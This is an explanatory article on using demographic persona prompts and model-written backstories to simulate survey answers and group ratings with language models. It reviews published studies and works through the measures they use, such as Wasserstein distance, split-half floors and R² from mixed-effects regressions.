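# Demographic persona prompts and life-story backstories for simulating group judgments with language models

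## What it means to ask a model to answer as a member of a group

In survey simulation, a language model answers questionnaires or rates texts in place of human respondents. Researchers usually want the answers that a particular group would give, such as older Republicans or Black women with a college degree. They try to get these answers by putting a description of a person before the question.

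In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether a decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion was good or bad for society. The question came from a July 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, of 10,221 members of its American Trends Panel (ATP), a standing panel of US adults whose survey rounds Pew calls waves. The decline was one of several developments that respondents judged on five options from "very good" to "very bad", with the order reversed for half of them (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 92 July 2021 Final Topline*, 2021).

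A model asked to answer the question as a particular kind of person receives one continuous text that starts with a profile. In a profile that Moon and colleagues wrote for another wave, the speaker says in the first person that he is male, white and non-Hispanic, 65 or older, with some college education but no degree and a household income between $30,000 and $40,000. The question, its five lettered options and the word "Answer" follow the profile, and the model continues from there. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, so researchers can read off the probabilities of the five letters and rescale them to sum to one. They can also have the model write an answer repeatedly and record each one.

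The text before the question is a persona prompt. If it states only demographic facts, as this one does, it is a demographic persona prompt. The main alternative is a backstory, a first-person life story usually written by a language model.

### Why researchers do it

The most obvious reason to simulate respondents is cost. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, suggested that social scientists use simulated respondents to test question wordings, sort good measures from bad ones and plan their analyses before paying any human participants; one of their simulated studies cost 29 dollars. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), proposals in market research also concentrate on early stages such as pretests and pilots. The same paper describes a system from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that covered 57 surveys about personal-care products. Its ranking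 of the products by purchase intent reached about 90 per cent of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice.

Outside surveys, persona prompts are also used with language models that score text in place of human raters. Human raters disagree, partly along demographic lines, on questions such as whether a comment is offensive. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 openly downloadable models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, first with no profile. The models' answers came closest to those of White, college-educated raters. Models without assistant training were further from Black raters than from White raters, by the equivalent of moving more than a third of the probability one point on a five-point scale. A model judge therefore has a default perspective even without a profile, and a persona prompt is an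 attempt to make it represent somebody else.

Moon and colleagues are more ambitious. They mention people whom surveys rarely reach, such as the homeless, the ill and the imprisoned, and they regard simulated subjects as a new kind of instrument rather than a cheaper version of a human study. This is more a hope than a finding, because they call their evidence on survey responses preliminary.

### Where the method comes from

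Argyle and colleagues worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that GPT-3 contained many slants, each tied to a kind of speaker, whereas most people treated bias as a single slant in a model. They also argued that the right text in front of a question could select among these slants. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which a model's patterns of ideas and attitudes match those of real human subgroups.

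An obvious difficulty is that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Their remedy, *silicon sampling*, follows from a line of probability. Let V be a vote and B a personal background. The overall vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

GPT-3 supplies both terms on the right, but its P(B), the mix of backgrounds in its training text, doesn't match the electorate. So the researchers replaced that term with the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. This correction works only to the extent that the other term, GPT-3's estimate of how people with a given background vote, is accurate.

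"Out of One, Many" gave GPT-3 a short first-person profile of each participant, written from up to ten facts, then measured how probable the model made each candidate's name as the ending of a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The paper calls these profiles backstories too, though they were only a few sentences long. The average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 0.391, compared with 0.404 among the human participants. The facts included party identification and ideology, which strongly predict a person's vote. The simulated vote matched the reported vote for 97 per cent of strong partisans. For independents in 2020, the figure was 53 per cent, which is close to chance.

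In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 ATP polls with the answers of 60 US demographic groups, and tested nine models on it. Without a persona prompt, most models' answers were about as far from the general public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers are from each other on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. The researchers then steered the models towards 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions. This moved most models modestly closer to the target group, but the groups a model had represented poorly before steering were still represented less well than the others afterwards.

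The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. A vote between two candidates is about the easiest item in political polling to predict when the profile includes party. OpinionQA covers topics from privacy to health and personal relationships, and its steering prompts typically named only one group membership.

### One person's answer and a group's spread of answers

Asking a model to answer as a member of a group can mean asking it to predict what one respondent with a given profile chose, or what share of the group chose each option. Much of the disagreement about whether simulation works comes from confusing these two tasks.

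Suppose that 100 people have exactly the same profile, and that 60 of them think the decline of organized religion is bad for society and 40 think it good. One simulation answers "bad" every time. It is right about 60 people, the most anyone could expect using only the profile, but it shows no disagreement within the group. Another simulation answers "bad" at random 60 per cent of the time. It reproduces the group's split, but on average it is right about only 52 people, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The second simulation therefore represents the group better but predicts individual answers less accurately. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes the same trade-off in the research literature, where matching the distribution more closely can lower accuracy on individual answers.

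The profile limits how well any model can predict an individual. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives an example from a US nutrition survey, in which two 67-year-old white women may have identical recorded characteristics even though one eats 800 kilocalories in a day and the other 2,200. A model given only those characteristics cannot tell the two women apart.

Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that they aimed to simulate groups and did not claim to simulate specific individuals. Their election results nonetheless measure accuracy at both levels. From 2012 to 2020, individual accuracy improved, with agreement with individual votes rising from 85 to 89 per cent, while group accuracy worsened, with the error in the overall Republican share growing from 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points.

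Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, deliberately measured the targets separately. They gave four models the demographics of respondents to the General Social Survey, a US attitude survey, and compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The table was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best model tied with it, and a simple regression on the same facts reached 62.2 per cent. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data, models giving single answers were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for the table. A tie with the table is reasonable when a model has only the profile to go on, but scoring so far below it on the World Values Survey means that the models made poor use of the profile.

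The group results were much better. When the researchers asked each model for a probability for every option, the pooled answers on the US survey differed from the human ones by only 0.011 to 0.023 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

This success has limits. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) simulated conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes at once. The models got the popularity of each attribute about right but did not consistently reproduce the combinations that people chose. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that models' average predictions followed average human answers across 133 questions, with a correlation of 0.774, but the spread of predictions was wrong in three of the four datasets. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports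 that samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Two groups can give the same average rating even when one is much more divided than the other. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men rated it 2 and two rated it 3. Two women rated it 1, one rated it 3 and one rated it 5. The averages are identical, although the women disagreed sharply while the men nearly agreed. Eight raters are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but the example shows why researchers compare whole distributions.

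The usual measure in this field is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It measures how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. For example, humans might split 50, 30 and 20 per cent across three ordered options, while a model splits 70, 20 and 10. The distance is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals, counted from the left, at each boundary between neighbouring options.

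| Share choosing | Humans | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Option 1 or 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.3 |

The distance is 0.3 steps. Moving the probability by hand gives the same figure. The model puts 20 percentage points too many on option 1, so 10 points must move one step and 10 must move two, for a total of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3.

Measures that ignore the order of the answer options don't capture how far a model's answers are from people's. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question to which every human answers "a great deal". Such measures would give the same score to a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all". On a four-option scale, the Wasserstein distance puts the first model one step from the human answer and the second three steps away.

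Longer scales allow larger distances, so some researchers divide the distance by the length of the scale, which is the number of options minus one. In the example, this gives 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. Santurkar and colleagues and Occhipinti and colleagues both do this, then subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score, here 0.85. Figures from different papers can be compared only if they use the same scaling.

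Even a perfect simulation would not score zero, because a survey is a sample, and a second sample of the same public would give slightly different results. Moon and colleagues estimated this difference by randomly splitting the human respondents into two equal halves, measuring the distance between the halves, and averaging over 100 such splits. The result is the human split-half floor, the lowest error a simulation could be expected to reach. For the wave with the religion question, the floor was 0.091. Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, scored 0.371 on that wave when its profile was written as questions and answers, about four times the floor. The floor depends on both the questions and the number of respondents. In a larger survey, the halves agree more closely, so the floor is lower.

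### Base and instruction-tuned models

The kind of model matters as much as the profile. Developers train a base model only to continue text, using a vast collection of writing by all kinds of people. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Nearly all chat products use instruction-tuned models.

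The further training tends to narrow the answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of this type, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, even where the public is divided. Like the simulation above that answers "bad" every time, it gave stock answers, which were the most common views of liberals and moderates. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Moon and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B on an ATP wave about food and biomedical issues, using the same question-and-answer profiles. The base version's answers were 0.238 from the human answers and the instruction-tuned version's were 0.422, compared with a floor of 0.057.

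Some of that difference may come from the measure. Occhipinti and colleagues point out that a spread-out prediction tends to score better against a spread-out human distribution even if it reflects nothing about the group, so they also checked how often a model's top answer was the group's most common one. The form of the request matters too. Chen and colleagues tested only chat-style models. On the US survey, the models' pooled single answers were 0.056 to 0.090 from the human distribution, several times further than when the same models had to state a probability for each option.

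## How demographic persona prompts are written and how they steer answers

Researchers have to turn the few recorded facts in a demographic profile into text before a model can use them. Santurkar and colleagues did this in three ways, which they called QA, Bio and Portray. In QA, the prompt contains background questions in Pew's wording with the answers filled in. In Bio, it contains a free-text self-description. In Portray, the researcher tells the model to pretend to be a member of the group. The table applies each format to the same invented person, a Republican in the South aged 65 or older.

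| Format | Text placed before the survey question |
|---|---|
| QA | Question: How old are you? A. 18–29, B. 30–49, C. 50–64, D. 65+. Answer: D. Question: Which part of the United States do you currently live in? A. Northeast, B. Midwest, C. South, D. West. Answer: C. Question: In politics today, do you consider yourself a… A. Republican, B. Democrat, C. Independent, D. Something else. Answer: A. |
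| Bio | Description: I am 65 or older. I live in the South. In politics, I am a Republican. |
| Portray | Pretend that you are a Republican aged 65 or older who lives in the South of the United States. |

QA, Bio and Portray present the same facts, but QA looks like a half-completed questionnaire, Bio like a self-introduction and Portray like an order to an assistant. The first two suit a base model better because Portray relies on the model having been trained to follow instructions.

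Direct instructions are the most common form of persona prompt. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers that simulated personas, 44 of which used prompts in ordinary language. Thirty of these addressed the model directly ("You are a…") and 14 described someone in the third person. Only four used an interview and four used first-person sentences.

Santurkar and colleagues tried all three formats on every question and kept whichever came closest to the human answers. This slightly inflates the modest gains they reported from steering, because a researcher without human answers can't know which format to pick.

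### From the profile to an answer

A persona prompt shifts only the probabilities of the answer options and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a model answering a question without a profile gives options A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03, with the other 0.40 spread over words that aren't answers. Dividing each figure by their sum, 0.60, gives shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. With the profile in front of the question, the options might receive 0.08, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.16. Dividing these by their sum, 0.80, gives shares of 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent. The profile's effect is the difference between the two sets of shares.

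Santurkar and colleagues removed the "Refused" option before rescaling and analysed refusals separately, since refusing has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They also checked how much probability the models assigned to the answer letters before rescaling. It was at least 30 per cent on average, which they considered enough for the rescaled shares to be meaningful.

When the answer is free text, or the model's provider doesn't disclose probabilities, researchers estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. This adds sampling noise. With 100 runs, an option that the model picks half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Lutz and colleagues compared the two methods on OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, by asking each question 100 times. The Wasserstein distance between the counted answers and the model's probabilities averaged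 0.034, so reading the probabilities from a single run is adequate, at least for this model.

Neither method helps if the model is far too certain. In 88 per cent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 0.999 of its probability on a single option, so a hundred runs would nearly always return the same answer. Its answers were further from the human distributions than random answers were. It was still good at picking the option that most people in a group chose, so it had captured something about the groups and failed only at reproducing their disagreements.

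### How much the wording matters

Researchers have warned about the wording of demographic persona prompts almost since the method began. In a 2023 preprint later published as *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues tested these prompts on six families of instruction-tuned models and seven datasets of subjective judgments, such as whether a comment is toxic. The effect of the prompts varied a lot between models and datasets, and also with the phrasing. Those models are now several generations old.

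Lutz and colleagues more carefully separated how a prompt assigns a role from how it conveys race and gender. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They assigned the role in three ways: a direct instruction, a third-person description ("Think of a…"), or an interview that the model continues as the interviewee. They conveyed race and gender in three ways: a plain phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", labelled categories as in a dataset, or just a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Combining these gave nine prompt types, each with two phrasings.

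On 100 ATP questions, the prompt types produced fairly similar answers. OLMo-2-7B came closest to the human respondents, with an average distance of 0.12 to 0.14 for all nine types, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format reduced the distance by 0.002 to 0.019 relative to a direct instruction, depending on the model, and the reduction was statistically significant in four of the five models. The choice of group made a bigger difference, with distances 0.030 to 0.041 lower for Black personas than for White ones. According to the paper, names also bring opinions closer to the human ones, but its regressions show this for only one model and a slight worsening for another.

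The format mattered much more when the models wrote freely. Lutz and colleagues asked for self-descriptions and social media profiles, then counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for a White or male reference group. "Resilience" was typical of the Black personas and "heritage" of several non-White groups. The interview format produced between 3.5 and 15.3 fewer marked words than a direct instruction, and names produced between 4.5 and 18.9 fewer than a plain phrase. When the prompt asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person and say how that person would describe themselves, 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions were not in English, although every prompt was. With the interview format, all of them were in English.

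These gains come with drawbacks. Models dropped the role more often in interviews, for example by refusing or by describing themselves as an AI. Gemma-3-27b, from Google, did so every time for some combinations of prompt and group, especially nonbinary interviewees, and the researchers excluded such responses from the comparison. Names can also suggest the wrong background. The surname Jeanbaptiste, which was meant to suggest a Black American, sometimes produced a history enthusiast from Paris.

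Hu and Collier's 2024 paper *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* found that reordering or rewording the persona variables changed little. This seems to contradict Lutz and colleagues' results, but the two studies varied different things. Hu and Collier shuffled or paraphrased the entries but kept the same format, which was direct instructions with labelled categories. The closest equivalent in Lutz and colleagues' experiment is switching between phrasings such as "You are" and "Act as". That changed the distance on survey questions by at most 0.006, so the papers agree on this point. Hu and Collier also used fixed answer options, whereas the large effects in Lutz and colleagues' study appeared in free text.

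For a survey simulation, using synonyms in the profile is a minor concern, but presenting the profile as an interview instead of an instruction is worth testing. The order of the answer options can matter more than either. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with no profile and the options shuffled, and the similarity between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and people in the Northeast fell from 0.764 to 0.713. The same model's scores for the poorest and richest income groups had differed by only 0.006. Part of the drop may have occurred because the human respondents had seen the options in their natural order.

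### Whose voice a group label calls up

If a prompt leads the model to imitate the wrong speaker, rewording it cannot fix the problem. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that group labels are prone to this because of how training text is collected. Text from the web rarely comes with facts about its author. When a label such as "blind person" appears, the passage is often about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A model given the label may therefore reproduce what outsiders write about the group rather than what its members say.

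To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a recruitment website for studies, and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves (insiders), and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would (outsiders). In the summer of 2023, four chat models answered the same questions after being told to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. The researchers collected 100 answers for each identity from each source. They then used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to the insiders' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. Four measures compared the wording or meaning of the texts, and two compared ratings on a five-point scale.

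The clearest results came from asking what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political topics such as immigration and gun regulation, this happened in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, 26 for a woman, and only 15 for a White person. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 had a speaker with impaired vision explain that they could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border, a starting point that few blind people seem likely to choose.

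White personas come first on one of these lists. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because White Americans seldom mention their own race, so text that names it tends to come from others. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision may be in the same position because others discuss them so often.

The counts look stronger than they are because the six measures all describe the same answers, so they are not independent tests. For many identities, the human insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly, so being closer to the outsiders sometimes means little. Judgments about short texts, such as whether a message is toxic, showed no sign of the problem, since neither the models' nor the participants' answers changed much with identity. That is somewhat reassuring for researchers who use persona prompts to rate text. The main evidence comes from open answers about identity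 and politics, not multiple-choice surveys. Researchers have since tested the same suspicion on Democrats and Republicans, as a later section describes.

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the label with a name. Authors' names appear next to their writing far more often than their race does, so using "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" might lead the model to text by Black men rather than text about them. They used two names for each of four groups. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of members of those groups, though not all the way and not in every model. Names helped White personas less. A name cannot convey disability or non-binary gender, where the problem was among the worst.

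### Flattening and caricature

The same experiment measured how much the 100 answers for each identity varied. In nearly every combination of model, identity and measure, the model's answers were less varied than those of real members of the group. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. One human respondent identifies as transmasculine and uses both "he" and "they".

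It is doubtful that the training objective discourages a range of answers by rewarding the most likely text, as Wang and colleagues argue. The usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If 60 per cent of writers continue a sentence one way and 40 per cent another, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives those continuations the same probabilities. Later training as an assistant is at least as plausible a cause, given how strongly it narrowed survey answers in Santurkar and colleagues' tests. All four models in this experiment had some training of that kind, so the results can't separate the two explanations. This matters in practice because a base model would avoid the effects of assistant training but not those of the original objective.

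Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, can make its wording more varied, but it makes every unlikely word more likely, including words that make no sense. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A split of 90 to 10 at the normal setting of 1 becomes roughly 83 to 17 at 1.4. At that higher setting, GPT-4 began to produce gibberish. Its answers contained as many unusual word combinations as the human answers, but they were still less varied in meaning.

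If the aim is only to get a wide range of ideas, for example when testing a product concept, demographic labels may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues compared them with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short descriptions of invented people that mentioned their pets and favourite meals. Those descriptions produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. The comparison did not include human answers, so it does not show whether this variety is realistic.

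A simulated group can also be too distinctive. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulation a caricature if it can be distinguished from a neutral answer and exaggerates the features that set the persona apart. They used 15 personas and had GPT-4 write 100 responses for each combination of persona and topic, as either forum comments or interview answers. To test the first criterion, they trained a classifier to tell a persona's responses from those of an unspecified "person". In the interviews, it was right more than 95 per cent of the time for every persona, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

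For the second, they collected two kinds of reference text: responses on the topic with no persona, and responses by the persona with no topic. The words typical of each define the two ends of a line, and each response gets a position on it according to its meaning. The exaggeration score is

(position of the simulation − position of the neutral answer) / (position of the persona with no topic − position of the neutral answer).

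A score of 0 means the persona talks about the topic as anybody would, and a score of 1 means it talks about itself as if there were no topic. If the neutral answer is at 0.1, the persona with no topic at 0.5 and the simulation at 0.2, the score is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25.

Nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored among the highest in both settings, as did Black personas in the forum and 80-year-olds in the interviews. For instance, when given the topic of computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about identity. Men and women scored lowest.

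Broad topics such as health or education also led to more exaggeration than narrow ones. When Cheng and colleagues made the health topic more specific in five steps, the exaggeration scores fell. They therefore recommend specific topics. This is good news for survey simulation, because the interview questions came from Pew surveys and scored about as low as the narrower forum topics.

A persona can score low and still be stereotyped. The "woman" persona scored low even though, with no topic set, it talked enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner. If a persona's neutral self-description is already a stereotype, the score only measures whether its other answers drift towards that stereotype. Cheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's answers only with each other, not with answers from real nonbinary or conservative people, so the scores cannot show how often members of these groups would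 bring up their identity unprompted.

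## How much of human judgment persona variables explain

The information in a persona profile limits how well any model can predict an individual's answer. Researchers can estimate this limit from human data alone.

Hu and Collier measured how much of human judgment persona variables explain in ten datasets where several people had rated the same texts, for example for toxicity or politeness. Persona variables are recorded facts about the raters. All ten datasets include demographics, and some add attitudes, such as political views, or behaviour, such as the kinds of websites a rater uses. For comparison, Hu and Collier analysed the presidential votes of 2,728 people in the 2012 American National Election Studies.

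### Separating the rater from the text

Ratings differ partly because texts do. Almost anybody will give a threat a higher toxicity rating than a recipe. To separate this from differences between raters, Hu and Collier fitted a mixed-effects regression to each dataset:

rating = constant + effect of the persona variables + offset of the text + remainder

The effect of the persona variables is a sum, so being a woman might add 0.2 to a rating and being over 60 might subtract 0.1, whatever the text. The offset, known as a random intercept, is how far above or below average people rate a given text. The remainder is everything else, including personal taste, lived experience and careless clicks. Hu and Collier also tried adding an offset for each rater, which hardly changed the estimated effects of the persona variables.

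If P, T and E are the variances of the last three parts, then

marginal R² = P / (P + T + E)

conditional R² = (P + T) / (P + T + E)

The marginal R² is the share of the variance in ratings that the persona variables predict by themselves, and the conditional R² is the share they predict together with the text. For the politeness of emails, the marginal R² is 1.4 per cent and the conditional R² is 45.4 per cent. The emails therefore account for 44 per cent of the variance, and nearly 55 per cent remains unexplained.

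| What people judged | Persona variables | Marginal R² | Conditional R² | P / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of behaviour (volunteers, 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5% | 51.3% | 1.0% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 45.4% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 31.9% | 4.1% |
| Social bias in posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 75.8% | 11.4% |
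| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 32.9% | 5.1% |
| Irony of replies | Demographics | 9.1% | 28.9% | 11.3% |
| Acceptability of behaviour (mostly US raters) | Demographics | 9.7% | 43.2% | 14.6% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 34.9% | 14.0% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | – | 71.9% |

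Hu and Collier report in their text that R² ranges from 1.4 to 10.6 per cent for the rating datasets, but their table also includes the 0.5 per cent in the first row. The raters in that dataset were volunteers who judged whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and much of the information about them is missing. R² is 9.7 per cent in a dataset where mostly American paid raters made the same kind of judgment. For toxicity ratings, it ranges from 1.7 to 10.6 per cent across three datasets. R² therefore depends on who the raters were and what researchers recorded about them, as well as on the kind of judgment.

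The toxicity data with the highest figure come from a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues. They include how important religion is to the rater and whether the rater considers toxic comments a problem. When Hu and Collier removed one variable at a time, the R² never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points. It fell most when they removed race and least when they removed whether the rater used news sites.

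The vote is much more predictable. Hu and Collier attribute this to political polarisation, but the profile also contained attitudes and behaviour, so the 71.9 per cent doesn't show how much demographics alone explain. The comparison is also a little unfair to the rating data, because everyone in the election survey answered the same question, whereas in a rating dataset the differences between texts add to the unexplained variance and lower the marginal R². The last column of the table, calculated from the two published figures, removes those differences to give the share of people's disagreement about the same text that the persona variables predict. For social bias, this raises the figure from 3.1 to 11.4 per cent, still far below the vote.

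### A small R² and a real difference between groups

Suppose two equally large groups rate a post for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Their averages are 2.4 and 2.8, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is 2.6, so each group's average is 0.2 away from it, and the variance between the groups is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within them is 1. The group therefore explains

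R² = 0.04 / (0.04 + 1) ≈ 4 per cent.

If someone predicts 2.6 for everybody, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is √1.04, or about 1.02. If they know each person's group and predict 2.4 or 2.8 accordingly, the typical error falls to 1, a reduction of about 2 per cent. The groups overlap so heavily that, if the ratings followed bell curves, a random member of the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a random member of the lower-rating group in only 61 per cent of pairs.

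Yet the difference of 0.4 is easy to detect, since its standard error is 0.1 with 200 raters in each group. A website that recruited all its raters from one group would get consistently different ratings from a website that recruited only from the other.

The low R² seriously limits predictions about individuals. The typical error shrinks by 1 − √(1 − R²), so an R² of 10 per cent reduces it by only 5 per cent. Even the R² of 71.9 per cent for the presidential vote reduces it by just under half.

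That limit does not apply to reproducing a group's spread of answers. A simulation that gave each group its own average and spread could match both distributions perfectly, with a Wasserstein distance of zero, while the R² stayed at 4 per cent. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) confuse the two targets in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, which compares three models with the World Values Survey answers of 63 demographic groups. They read Hu and Collier's result as a ceiling on how closely a model that knows only demographics can match a distribution.

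A low R² does suggest that the group label can't add much. In the example, a simulation that ignored the groups and reproduced everyone's pooled ratings would be only 0.2 steps from each group, so a perfect persona prompt could improve on it by at most 0.2 steps. If a model is a whole step off for both groups, most of its error has little to do with which group it is simulating.

Groups can differ in their judgments even when R² is zero, because R² compares only their averages. Occhipinti and colleagues report a Reddit comment on which men and women differed only in how much they disagreed among themselves, so gender would explain none of the variance in judgments of that comment.

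### What the regression leaves out

Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it assumes that each variable has the same effect for everyone. Suppose that young women and older men average 3 on some question, that young men and older women average 2, and that the four groups are equally large. Women, men, the young and the old then all average 2.5, so a regression with separate effects for gender and age would explain none of the variance. A model that includes the interaction between gender and age could predict every group's average. With a standard deviation of 1 within each group, its R² would be 0.25 / 1.25 = 20 per cent.

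The regression also gives each variable the same effect for every text. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) observes that a rater's background seems to matter most when the text concerns it, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. An effect confined to a few texts nearly vanishes in the average. A language model could in principle pick up both kinds of pattern, so the published R² is not a strict upper limit even for predicting individuals.

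Small samples raise the R², because a regression with many variables also fits chance patterns. For the Kumar toxicity data, the marginal R² is 10.6 per cent across more than 100,000 comments, but 20 per cent in the much smaller sample, drawn from 600 items, that Hu and Collier used to test language models. Chance patterns probably explain some of this difference.

### How much of the predictable part a language model captures

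Hu and Collier then returned to the election survey to compare language models with a trained regression. They selected 600 respondents and 21 questions, from how often people pray to whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt. They paired each question with two different sets of persona variables, which made 42 tests, and calculated two figures for each:

- The target R² is the share of the differences among people's answers that a linear regression on the persona variables explains.
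- The predicted R² is the share that a language model's answers explain when the model gets the same variables in a persona prompt and no example answers.

The two figures rose together. In the highlighted result, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, an open 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 with further training on human preferences, captured 81 per cent of the target R².

The 81 per cent is a share of the variance the regression explains, not of all the differences between people, although the paper's introduction loosely describes it that way. The regression explained 66 per cent of the variance in approval of the president's handling of the economy, so the model would explain 81 per cent of that, or about 53 per cent of the variance. For laws that let police check suspects' immigration status, the regression explained 22 per cent and the model would explain about 18. These figures are illustrations, since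 the 81 per cent summarises all the tests and individual questions can deviate from it.

No model outperformed the regression. The models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and the base model Llama-2-70b did much worse than most of the larger models. When the target R² was below 10 per cent, even the best models often captured almost none of the variance. These failures must come from the second set of persona variables, because with the first set the regression explained at least 22 per cent of the variance for every question. The questions were the same, but the profiles in the second set contained less information relevant to them.

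Because most rating datasets have a marginal R² below 10 per cent, Hu and Collier conclude that persona prompts can't reliably simulate different perspectives on such tasks. Persona prompts brought modest gains in their tests on four of the datasets, which is consistent with this conclusion. But the 10 per cent threshold comes from a survey in which everyone answered the same question, so the last column of the table above is the fairer comparison. Five of the ten rating datasets are slightly above 10 per cent in that column, so persona prompts may have a little more variation to capture than the paper suggests.

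The two R² figures also differ in strictness. The regression was fitted to the human answers, and the paper reports no test on other respondents, so its R² is probably somewhat too high, which makes the language model look worse by comparison. The predicted R² makes the model look better, because it measures whether the model's answers rise and fall with people's, and a constant error of one point would not lower it. In a separate check on the presidential vote, Tulu-2-dpo-70b had a predicted R² of 36 per cent against a target of 50. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20.

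Newer models may well capture more than 81 per cent of what a regression can explain, but they still can't predict much from a profile that contains little information about the answer.

### Training a model on the raters themselves

Perhaps prompted models do poorly on rating tasks because they haven't been trained on how background relates to ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by further training (fine-tuning) Llama-3-8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings cover the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations.

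Each version of the model predicted the rating a particular person gave. One version received only the text, while the others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both. The researchers trained every version 30 times to make sure small differences weren't due to chance.

Demographics slightly improved the models' predictions on new texts rated by people from the training data, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For people who were not in the training data, neither kind of information gave noticeably better predictions than the text alone. This is expected for ID numbers, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how older women, say, tend to rate.

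Rare profiles explain the contradiction. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with no more than a high-school education. Those four facts identify him, so the model can learn to associate them with his personal habits. Most of the gain from demographics came from raters with unique profiles, while predictions for raters with common profiles did not consistently improve. The researchers mention that people with rare backgrounds may instead have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly.

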